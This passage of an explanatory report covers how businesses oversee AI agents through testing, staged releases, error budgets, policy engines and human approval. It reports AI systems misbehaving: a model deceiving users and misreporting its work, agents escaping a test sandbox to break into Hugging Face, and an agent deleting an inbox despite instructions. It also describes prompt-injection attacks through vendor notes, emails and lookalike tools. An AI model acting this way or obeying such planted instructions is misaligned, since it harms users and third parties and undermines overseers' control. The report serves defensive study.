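Bowman's essay recommends that researchers who know all the checks test them together by building a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If the researchers succeed, the checks need work, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. A shop can run a cheaper version by planting false complaints among the real ones and recording which wrong refunds get past every check. This test has the same limitation, since staff can plant only the kinds of fraud they have thought of.

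More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless refunds, together they will flag about 5.9% of them. For a shop that makes 1,000 refunds a day, that is nearly 60 needless investigations a day.

### When the warnings stop

Bowman's second hypothesis, that a model which passes is very likely aligned, also depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose that sound models always pass and that six independent checks together miss 0.4% of faulty ones. If half of all training attempts produce a faulty model, about 0.4% of the models that pass are faulty. If 99% of attempts produce a faulty model, that share rises to about 29%, because sound models are so rare. If all six checks also share a gap that lets through 10% of faulty models, the two shares become about 9% and 91%.

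This calculation treats each attempt as independent, but a developer changes the training in response to what the checks found. Fixing the cause makes the next model more likely to be sound, but removing only the symptom that set off the check may produce a model that has the same fault and passes. Bowman calls this selection pressure against the bumpers. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, whereas one with only two or three might, if unlucky, go wrong after a handful of attempts. He advises adding new checks late in the process if it has taken many rounds.

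Something similar happens when a shop rewrites its agent's prompt until the agent correctly handles all 200 complaints in a test file. The prompt may then work for those complaints and not much else. The shop can hold back 50 of them and try them only at the end, but it can do that only once or twice before the prompt becomes fitted to those 50 too.

Many warnings are also ambiguous, because tests of behaviour don't distinguish an honest error from a pattern of deliberate misconduct. Bowman leaves it to well-informed experts to judge when a sign is serious. He also says that how much a developer should investigate depends partly on whether its competitors are already taking much greater risks. The checks could therefore become less effective in a race, when developers are most likely to be careless.

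Bowman also does not expect the method to work indefinitely. A model that reasoned much better than people might evade the checks in ways no human tester had imagined, and existing training methods might stop working on it. He hopes early AGI systems could do much of the safety research by then. Businesses face a nearer problem, because a supplier may replace the model every few months, and a check that caught 60% of the old model's errors may catch fewer of the new one's.

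### Staged release, rollback and circuit breakers

Software engineers have long assumed that some faults will get through testing. The usual precaution is a staged release, or "canary". Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version, compare it with the old one, and continue the release only if the new version does about as well. If a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles, giving it only 5% of the traffic limits those failures to 1% of all requests, instead of the 20% that would fail if everyone got it at once. Software can monitor the comparison and return to the old version when the gap grows too wide, a process called automatic rollback.

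The practice is routine in ordinary businesses. At CloudKitchens, which provides kitchens for delivery restaurants, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary, Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. They expect companies to want stronger protection of this kind as AI writes more of their code.

The refund shop could try a new prompt on 50 of its 1,000 daily refunds. If the prompt made the agent pay the wrong amount one time in five, there would be about ten bad refunds on the first day instead of 200, and anyone checking the 50 would easily notice the problem. Running both prompts at once also makes their results easier to compare than those in Project Vend, where Anthropic compared one period with a later one.

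A canary is much worse at finding rare errors. At 50 refunds a day, the one-in-10,000 mistake with a hotel's order would appear on average once every 200 days, which is longer than anyone runs a canary. A rollback also restores the old prompt but doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

A circuit breaker handles faults that appear after the release is complete. When failures pass a set level, the software stops sending requests to the failing part, waits, and then lets a few through to check whether it has recovered. In the shop, a breaker could suspend unattended refunds and send customers to staff if more than five of the last 100 refunds didn't match the order records.

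Someone has to choose the threshold for a canary or a breaker. Google's guide warns that a strict definition of acceptable behaviour produces false alarms, while a loose one lets bad releases through. It also warns that engineers may start to ignore or switch off a canary that raises too many false alarms, which is another form of approval fatigue.

### Error budgets

Every service makes some errors, and a company needs a way to decide how many are too many. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the error budget, which Google uses to make this decision. Managers set a target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. In Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail on 1,000 of them. Developers can release new versions as long as some budget remains. If errors exceed the budget,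 developers stop all changes except top-priority and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

Google adopted error budgets because its developers and reliability engineers had conflicting goals. The company judged developers largely on how fast they released new features, and reliability engineers on how rarely the service failed. An agreed limit on failures gave the two groups a better basis for decisions than who negotiated harder. Developers who had little budget left began to ask for more testing themselves. According to Google, this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release.

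Google also treats the target as a maximum. If a service is far more reliable than it needs to be, its team is missing chances to add features. An error budget is therefore more useful than most bumpers to someone who wants agents to have more autonomy, because a good record becomes a reason to give them more to do.

Suppose the shop's agent issues 30,000 refunds a month and the shop accepts errors in 0.5% of them, a budget of 150 errors a month. While the agent stays within the budget, the shop can consider raising the refund cap or adding a tool. Once the agent has made 150 errors, the shop stops expanding what it can do. If a bad prompt pushed the error rate to 2%, or 20 a day, the budget would last seven and a half days. Thurgood's policy also requires a formal review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, here more than 30 wrong refunds.

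Even if the shop stopped expansion, the agent would go on making 20 mistakes a day until the shop restored the old prompt or suspended refunds, so the shop needs a breaker as well as a budget.

The shop would also find it much harder than Google to count its errors. When a web request fails, the server usually returns an error code that a monitoring program can count. A refund to the wrong customer goes through normally, so someone has to read the case to find the mistake. If a reviewer samples 300 refunds a month, an error rate of 0.5% would show up as one or two mistakes and a rate of 1% as about three, too small a difference to tell the rates apart. A sample of 3,000 would show about 15 mistakes at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one. At $3 a review, the larger sample would cost $9,000 a month, a substantial part of the $66,000 a month that the agent saves in staff time. Without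 such a sample, the shop would have to rely on complaints, and customers rarely report being refunded too much.

A plain count also treats all errors alike. If each of the 150 errors costs $40, the month's loss is $6,000, but if each is a $20,000 hotel refund, the loss is $3 million. The shop could set its budget in dollars instead, but some harms don't convert well into dollars. Google compares an address-book service that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers can fix the first fault while the service runs, but the second may justify shutting it down.

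In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote that some losses must never occur in Google's products now, such as privacy breaches and lost data, and that these have "error budgets of zero". Similarly, an agent with access to account data must never disclose one customer's history to another, however many other requests it has handled correctly.

### The conditions for catching to be enough

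A company can rely on catching mistakes if it can detect the harm, stop it in time and reverse what has already happened. Suppose the 300 people who copy the $450 refund message arrive evenly over 24 hours, so the shop loses $5,625 an hour. If a monitor detects the problem within an hour and someone suspends refunds 15 minutes later, the shop loses about $7,000. If the shop doesn't find out until the next morning's audit, it could lose $135,000.

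The shop probably won't get the $7,000 back, but it can afford the loss, so a bumper may still be good enough. Catching a mistake afterward can be enough even when the loss is permanent, as long as the loss is small and the company itself can afford to bear it. But if the agent emails a customer's history to a stranger, the customer is harmed, and most of the harm is done as soon as the stranger reads it. Even an instant alarm would come too late, so the shop has to prevent the email from being sent.

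Delaying a change gives people time to stop it only if they know it is pending. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a Google program that reduced the computing resources reserved for a service when the service seemed not to need them. In 2021, the program received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated that its reserved resources should be cut to far below what it was using. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage, even though the harm was reversible and Google had had weeks to prevent it.

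Bowman found the same kind of question hard to answer at Anthropic. For months, most of the work on the sabotage assessment was talking to hundreds of people to find out who would see a given piece of strange behaviour, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. He said that neither Anthropic nor any other leading AI company yet had all the infrastructure it would need to argue convincingly that it would catch sabotage in time.

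### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's researchers had found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will now look for the cause and keep refining the model, a process very close to Bowman's loop.

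The conditions were favourable because the faults showed up in tests, customers could not use the model until OpenAI released it, and OpenAI could cancel the launch without having to undo anything. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of a warning, but not how many faults the tests miss. The published accounts also rely largely on OpenAI's own description of the results.

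Correcting the mistake may also be difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), she says safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Training the model to stop and ask more often might make it give up early again.

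In the other case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

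The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took about another week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and announced it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* adds that OpenAI employees found the evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. Both articles draw on unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies, but OpenAI did not say what they were.

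OpenAI also had earlier chances to step in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the technical report, says a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI missed that and other warning signs or failed to act on them. The trouble was detectable in time to stop it, but the response failed, as it had at Google in 2021. The harm was also much harder to reverse than a cancelled launch, because it fell on other companies. Hugging Face can repair its systems, but it can't undo the intrusion by somebody else's agents.

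The intrusion also shows a weakness in relying on checks before release. One of the two models involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, and it did its damage during a test. Auditing an agent that can use tools is itself risky, so the audit needs hard limits that don't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

OpenAI similarly concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and containing an attack must be independent of one another. It plans to improve monitoring and centralise its response to incidents. It also says that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June didn't make anyone stop the tests, and another would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

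## How does a business rule become a limit the agent cannot ignore?

To make a business rule a hard limit, somebody first has to turn a sentence from the company handbook into a test that software can run on every action. Unlike an alarm, the limit then works without anyone having to respond to it. Some rules convert easily, but others lose most of their meaning in the process.

### Five rules for a purchasing agent

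*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) works through the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. The agent can search catalogues of approved vendors, look up contracts, compare quotes, draft purchase orders and write to vendors. The company has five rules for it.

| Rule | Fixed before the agent starts | Checked at the tool call | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | Which vendor directory the agent can see | Whether the vendor's ID is on the approved list | The lookup, the decision and the order |
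| A person must approve purchases above €5,000 | The threshold and who may approve | The amount, and whether an approval exists | Who asked, the approval and the time |
| The agent may use only the systems its task requires | The access its credentials give | Whether this tool and action are permitted | Access granted, used and refused |
| Supplier rankings should be fair, explainable and open to challenge | How the ranking works | Nothing exact; people review exceptions | Audit reports, explanations and exceptions |
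| Every change must be traceable and replayable | How long the company keeps the records | Whether the software is recording the call | The agent, its inputs, the result and the decision |

The €5,000 threshold is only an illustration, and Koch proposes a design method without testing it on a working agent.

The third rule is least privilege, which makes the others easier to enforce. If the agent's credentials work only in the purchasing system, a check on the vendor's ID covers every way the agent can spend money. If the agent also has a company credit card, it can buy from any website without going through the vendor check.

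Koch makes a rule precise enough to implement by writing it as a list of seven items, ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. For the vendor rule, the actor *a* is the purchasing agent, the action *x* is creating a purchase order, and the resource *r* is the vendor's record. The condition φ is that the vendor is on the approved list, and the decision δ is to allow or deny. The evidence ε is a signed record of that decision, and the owner *o* is the purchasing department. The owner is easy to leave out, but without one, nobody is responsible for removing a bankrupt vendor from the list.

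The fairness rule doesn't fit this form because nobody can fill in φ. Koch recommends enforcing a rule at the tool call when software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule has a definite answer, and a later correction would come too late. A rule that a vendor must be on a list meets all three conditions. But deciding whether a ranking is fair takes human judgement, and an auditor may see the unfairness only after comparing a year of orders.

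The company could replace "fair" with a countable requirement, such as three quotes for every purchase. Software can enforce that, but an agent could collect three quotes and still favour the same supplier every time. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading shortcut like this. Even the €5,000 rule needs interpretation. A software subscription at €450 a month is below the threshold if the company counts each monthly payment, but above it if the company counts the annual total of €5,400.

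### One purchase order

Suppose the sales team needs six laptops, and the agent finds an approved vendor that sells them for €1,150 each. The agent proposes a tool call to create an order for €6,900.

A checkpoint between the agent and the purchasing system first puts the agent's request into a standard form. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial system that removes differences such as field order, so two versions of the same request get the same decision. The system then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes.

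The next check covers identity and scope. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) built a gateway for a business software platform. It checks the permissions of the person who gave the agent its task, and which company, brand and location the action affects. The sales manager may be allowed to buy equipment for the sales office but not for a warehouse in another city. The gateway takes these facts from the company's own systems, so the agent can't gain access by claiming to work for somebody else.

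The policy engine, a program that evaluates the company's rules, then decides whether to allow the call, deny it or escalate it. A common request format has four parts: the principal making the request, the action, the resource and the context. In readable pseudocode, the rules for the laptops might look like this:

```
when the agent asks to create a purchase order:
    total = the order's value in euros,
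            calculated by the purchasing system

    if the vendor is not on the approved list:
        deny
    else if total > 5,000 and nobody has approved this exact order:
        escalate to the budget owner
    else:
        allow

    if any of these facts is unavailable:
        deny
    in every case:
        record the order, the decision and the version of this rule
```

The purchasing system calculates the order total because the agent could get it wrong. The vendor check comes before the manager's approval, so a busy manager can't approve an order to a vendor the company has rejected. The same rule would be weaker in a prompt. For example, an agent deleted one user's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting.

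The laptops cost more than €5,000, so the engine escalates the order and the gateway holds it. In Pan and Hou's system, a held task stays on hold even if the software restarts. The budget owner's approval must apply only to this order. Otherwise the agent could get approval for €6,900 and then order €9,600 worth of laptops. Fatmi's system issues a signed permit tied to the hash, and the program that carries out the action rejects any request that doesn't match its permit.

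The purchasing system now places the order. If the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may try again, so the gateway also checks for duplicates. Fatmi sent one request a million times through 64 parallel processes, and the system never carried it out twice.

Finally, the checkpoint records the request's hash, the version of the rules, the decision and the time. Each record in Fatmi's system also includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. If an auditor asks why the company bought the laptops, the record shows which rule applied and who approved the exception.

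In Fatmi's tests on one computer, these checks took a median of 2.2 milliseconds, and the slowest 5% took 9.6 milliseconds or more. In 200 tests that simulated a timeout or an emergency stop, the system denied or postponed the action every time. Fatmi also reports that every attempt to bypass the checkpoint failed, including 10,000 direct calls to a tool. However, the paper gives the system's coverage in normal use as 99.93%, which by its own definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults introduced on purpose during the test, but this doesn't explain how an action could run without a permit. He works for the system's developer, and no independent researcher has repeated the tests.

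### Rules about sequences

Suppose the purchasing agent reads a confidential contract with one vendor, then mentions that vendor's discount when asking a competitor for a quote. Least privilege permits both actions because the agent's task requires reading contracts and emailing vendors, and the €5,000 rule doesn't apply because the agent hasn't bought anything. A rule that prevents the leak has to depend on what the agent has already done.

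Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps a path, and define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is the path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is information the company keeps about all its agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, so its result does not depend on what the agent has read.

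One of their policies is meant to prevent leaks. The company gives each source of data a sensitivity level, and the software remembers the highest level the agent has read. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy calculates a score by dividing that level by the top level on the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, with vendor catalogues at 0 and contracts at 3. An email to a vendor scores 0 if the agent has read only catalogues, and 0.75 if it has also read a contract.

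The scores from several policies combine as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)..., the chance that the action breaks at least one of them. If another policy gives the email 0.2 because the task has already taken an unusual number of steps, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8. The company can then escalate any action that scores above, say, 0.5.

The arithmetic is more exact than its inputs. The 0.75 comes from dividing one number that somebody chose by another, and nobody has observed that three out of four such emails leak data. Multiplying the scores also assumes that the policies are independent. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of these scores as an open problem and expect most real policies to give a simple yes or no.

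The software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether a person has approved the task, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. A running total would also catch an agent that splits the laptops into two orders of €3,450 each. If the agent places those orders in separate tasks, each task has its own path, so the company has to keep the total in the shared information Σ. The company also needs this shared record if the agent that read the contract asks a second agent to write the email, because the second agent's path contains nothing confidential.

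A rule based on what the agent has read will also block some harmless actions. Once the agent has opened a contract, every email to a vendor scores 0.75, even one that only asks for a delivery date. CaMeL, a system from Google Research, is more selective because it tracks where each piece of data came from. One part plans the task from the user's request without seeing untrusted data, and the software checks where the values in each call came from before running it. In principle, it can block an email that contains the discount and allow one about delivery dates.

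### Duties and exemptions

Many business rules require something to happen after an action. For example, a company may allow a large payment as long as somebody then reports it to a regulator. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that policy engines that only permit or prohibit actions can't properly express such rules. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, can also express obligations that an agent takes on when it acts and dispensations that release it from them.

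The paper's main example is an agent that makes payments. A general rule prohibits it from making high-value payments, but a higher-priority permission allows them if the treasury approves them. Each approved payment creates an obligation to file a report with the US government within 15 days. If the other party belongs to an exempt category, a dispensation removes this obligation but leaves the rest of the policy in place.

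The priority between two rules is part of the policy, so an auditor can see why a permission overrode a prohibition. In Cedar, a widely used policy language from Amazon, a prohibition always overrides a permission. This is safer when someone has made a mistake, but whoever writes the policy has to build any exception into the prohibition.

A deontic policy can also apply to a whole category. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the company's data model lists a genetic test as a type of protected health information, so a ban on reading protected information covers it automatically. This is easier than naming every type of record in the rule, although somebody still has to put each new type in the right category.

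An obligation doesn't guarantee that the agent will act. The software always creates the obligation to file the report and sets a deadline, but it relies on the agent to file it and can only alert somebody if the agent doesn't. If the report is essential, a conventional program could file it as part of the payment.

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that returned each decision in under 10 milliseconds. It simulates the check on the treasury's approval and doesn't yet verify a real signature. The payment example shows how easily a legal rule can change when it is written as code. US law requires a Currency Transaction Report for cash transactions above $10,000, but the sample code requires one for every payment the treasury approves.

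### Rules written for each task

A permanent rule has to allow everything the agent might need for any of its tasks. An agent that sometimes emails vendors needs access to email, but not while it is comparing prices. Under least privilege, the agent would ideally have different permissions for each task, but setting them would be far too much work for a person.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules. Before the agent sees any outside data, the model reads the user's request and lists the tools and inputs the task requires. Ordinary software blocks any call outside that list and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way.

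An agent often learns which permissions it needs only after it has started a task. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which contains a request for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The agent now needs permission to read the messages and post the summary. Another message contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission.

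Progent lets the model propose changes to the rules as the agent works. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the old rules with the new ones. A change takes effect automatically if it only removes permissions, but needs approval if it would permit even one new call. An attacker who fools the model can't widen the agent's permissions without also fooling whoever approves the change.

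Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent performed its legitimate tasks about as well. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They configured Progent to approve every new permission automatically, so these results don't depend on a careful reviewer.

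In AgentDojo, most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the initial rules, which lowered the rate to 2.5% even without updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, which suggests that agents can work with fewer interruptions.

### The cost in completed tasks

A low attack success rate can make a set of rules look better than it is. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, the attack fails even when the rules would have allowed it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *AJAR* that one of AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer worked on their undefended agent, so a defence could score perfectly against that attack without blocking anything.

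They therefore tested the rules directly. For AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks, they generated 10,471 possible tool calls at different stages of the work and recorded which ones each system allowed. They counted the unneeded calls each system allowed, giving an irreversible payment 27 times as much weight as a harmless read. They also measured how many necessary calls each system allowed and, separately, how many tasks the agent finished with and without the system.

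Three of the systems rely on rules or plans that a model writes for each task. In the results below, that model is Anthropic's Sonnet 5. AC4A is an access-control system whose rules stay fixed throughout the task. The last two rows are for comparison.

| System | Unneeded access left open (weighted) | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
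| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| List of permitted tools | 35.5% | 100% | – | – |
| List of exact calls | 0.2% | 91% | – | – |

Limiting an agent to a list of permitted tools leaves more than a third of the unneeded access open, because an agent that may send money can send it to anyone. Restricting the tools' inputs as well helps a great deal, but the researchers wrote the list of exact calls from the benchmark's own solutions, which a company wouldn't have.

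The three systems left about the same amount of access open, and the differences were too small for the test to rank them reliably. Progent did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed overall, whereas AC4A prevented it from completing about two in five of those it would otherwise have finished. When the smaller model Haiku 4.5 wrote AC4A's rules, the agent completed only 39.2% of its tasks. Tight limits evidently don't have to make an agent less useful, but badly fitted ones can stop it from finishing many tasks without making it any safer.

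A single refusal can ruin a whole task if every later step depends on it, but sometimes the agent can finish the task by a different route. This may be why Progent, which explains each refusal to the agent, did so well despite refusing a tenth of the necessary calls.

In one of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Sharma and colleagues tested each system with the correct amount and three wrong ones: 0, 0.01 and 12,000. Progent and AC4A allowed all four. CaMeL blocked all four, including the correct one.

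The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's records confirm 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded, and Sharma and colleagues assigned the rest using fixed rules. They also chose the harm weights, although other weights left the ranking largely unchanged. They tested two further systems in which a model judges each call as it comes, rather than enforcing written rules.

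Evidence from working businesses is scarcer. Pan and Hou tested their gateway on 537 tasks from a platform that manages operations for chains with several brands and locations. An agent with no controls completed 62.4% of the tasks, while the full system completed 88.9%. The rate of high-risk operations that ran without review fell from 12.8% to 0.5%. However, the full system also includes models that review plans, check results and repair failed work, and these alone could explain the higher completion rate. When the gateway stayed in place but no model reviewed the plans, the rate of unreviewed high-risk operations rose to 6.3%.

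It is more useful to compare Pan and Hou's full system, which checks risky tasks more heavily than simple ones, with a version that applied every check to every task. The uniform version completed 85.2% of tasks, fewer than the full system, at more than twice the cost. Pan and Hou attribute the lower completion rate to timeouts and unnecessary interruptions. They developed the system themselves, and their safety measure counts missing reviews, so a system designed to require reviews will naturally score well.

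### Products that enforce rules

A company can use an existing checkpoint instead of building its own. AWS's AgentCore service checks tool calls against rules written in Cedar. Open Policy Agent, a free policy engine that came from cloud management, uses a language called Rego. An older standard, XACML, lets a policy attach extra requirements to a decision, though Joshi and colleagues object that it doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them. They also list Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a gateway from Cisco among the products that make the decision outside the model.

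Some vendors want to bring more of a company's controls into one engine. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose one for their employer, SuperAgentX, in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. It returns a decision and a list of further steps, such as getting an approval or notifying someone. One rule could then both escalate the laptop order and make sure the finance team hears about it.

Buyers need to check where a product enforces its rules. A2AS, a security framework from Wallarm, has a component called "codified policies", but according to Joshi and colleagues, it mostly puts the policies in the model's context and relies on the model to follow them. In that form, the policies are instructions that the model may misinterpret or follow only partly, as A2AS's own developers acknowledge.

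### How rules fail

A policy engine can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow a harmful action. In Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that got past Progent used malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. A purchasing agent might find a tool called "verify vendor" that sends the vendor's bank details to a criminal. A rule that permits the tool by name would allow the call. Shi and colleagues reduced successful attacks to zero with rules written by people who knew which tools to trust. The company has to vet each tool before adding it, because the description may be false.

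The agent may also reach a system without passing the checkpoint. Users can install Progent without changing the agent's code by redirecting the agent's traffic, but that version can't control tools built into the agent. An agent that can run programs might write a script that contacts the mail server directly. Pan and Hou say their gateway is architecturally impossible to bypass, but they report no attempts to bypass it. A company can make bypassing much harder by keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach and configuring the mail server to accept messages only from the gateway.

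Rules also need maintenance. If a supplier renames the "amount" field in its purchasing tool to "total", a rule that checks "amount" may stop working. A system that blocks everything it doesn't recognise will halt all purchases until somebody fixes the rule, while one that allows unrecognised calls will let every order through. The first failure is safer, and people are far more likely to notice it.

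Letting a model write the rules saves work but makes them less predictable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes handwritten Progent rules as prone to error, and criticises the automatic version for relying on a model to recognise malicious instructions. Progent's solver reduces that risk by identifying every new permission, but it can't determine whether the permission is appropriate. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests with identical inputs, the five systems gave the same answer only 91% to 98% of the time. A company using such a system would need to retest it after each change to the model.

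People may also loosen the rules a little at a time. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that start with an agent that only advises, then relax its confirmation requirements until it can act alone under controls meant for a pilot. Keeping the €5,000 threshold in a policy file at least makes each change visible. If the threshold is buried in the agent's settings, an engineer might raise it to €20,000 to clear a backlog and forget to change it back.

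Rules about tool calls cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer one product over other valid choices. An approved vendor could write a catalogue entry that makes the purchasing agent rank its product first, and the agent might then place a €4,800 order that passes every check. The order would still break the rule about fair rankings, which the company has to leave to auditors and reviewers to enforce.

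## Does it help to have a person approve each action?

Companies have people approve an agent's actions partly because people can judge things that written rules can't cover, such as whether the agent treated vendors fairly. A manager may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that the company is about to drop a vendor. Recording who approved an action also makes that person accountable for the result.

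Accountability is the easiest to obtain, because the log records who clicked "approve", whether or not they read the request. Judgment requires more information than most approval requests contain. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. The company permits the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the user allowed, exactly what the agent is about to send, and which earlier steps produced the file.

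Reviewers also need expertise, attention and a reason to say no. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person approving an agent's actions is often the one using it to get work done. A sales manager waiting for six laptops has little reason to hold up the order.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user's permission before running a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

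The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model reviews each action in the user's place, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The rest of this table can be calculated from Anthropic's figures on how often the testers and auto mode disagreed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
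| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows how much a company would gain by adding a person as a second check behind an automatic one. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than auto mode alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, though some testers who reached 50 prompts may have been careless from the start, since people who click faster see more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

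The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file would have no consequences for them, and they might be more careful with their own employer's systems. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are harder to spot.

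Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers, and its agents are more useful if they can run for hours without stopping. No independent group has repeated the experiment. Still, if the testers had caught three times as much, they would have caught about 41%, less than half of what auto mode blocked.

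The experiment measured only missed dangers. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison also needs to count how many harmless commands each side would stop.

Even a weak reviewer can be worth having if each error is expensive, but a 13.6% catch rate would be too low for the refund shop. With its $500 cap, the shop needed reviewers to catch about 15% of the large errors to break even. At 13.6%, it would lose about $18 a day, and at 5% it would lose $190. Staff who review 30 large refunds a day may do much better than testers clicking through coding prompts, but the shop would have to check that.

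### Commands and plans

In real use, people refuse only 3% of Claude Code's requests for a single permission, according to Anthropic. That figure doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. The low refusal rate is worrying mainly because the experiment found that people also approve most plainly dangerous requests.

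Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They can judge a plan because it describes what the agent intends to do for them, and it arrives once per task instead of every few seconds. But someone may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% suggests that users engage with plans but doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous steps. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to test that.

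### When people write their own rules

Coding prompts are technical, so people might do better with everyday actions described in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

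Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

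| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
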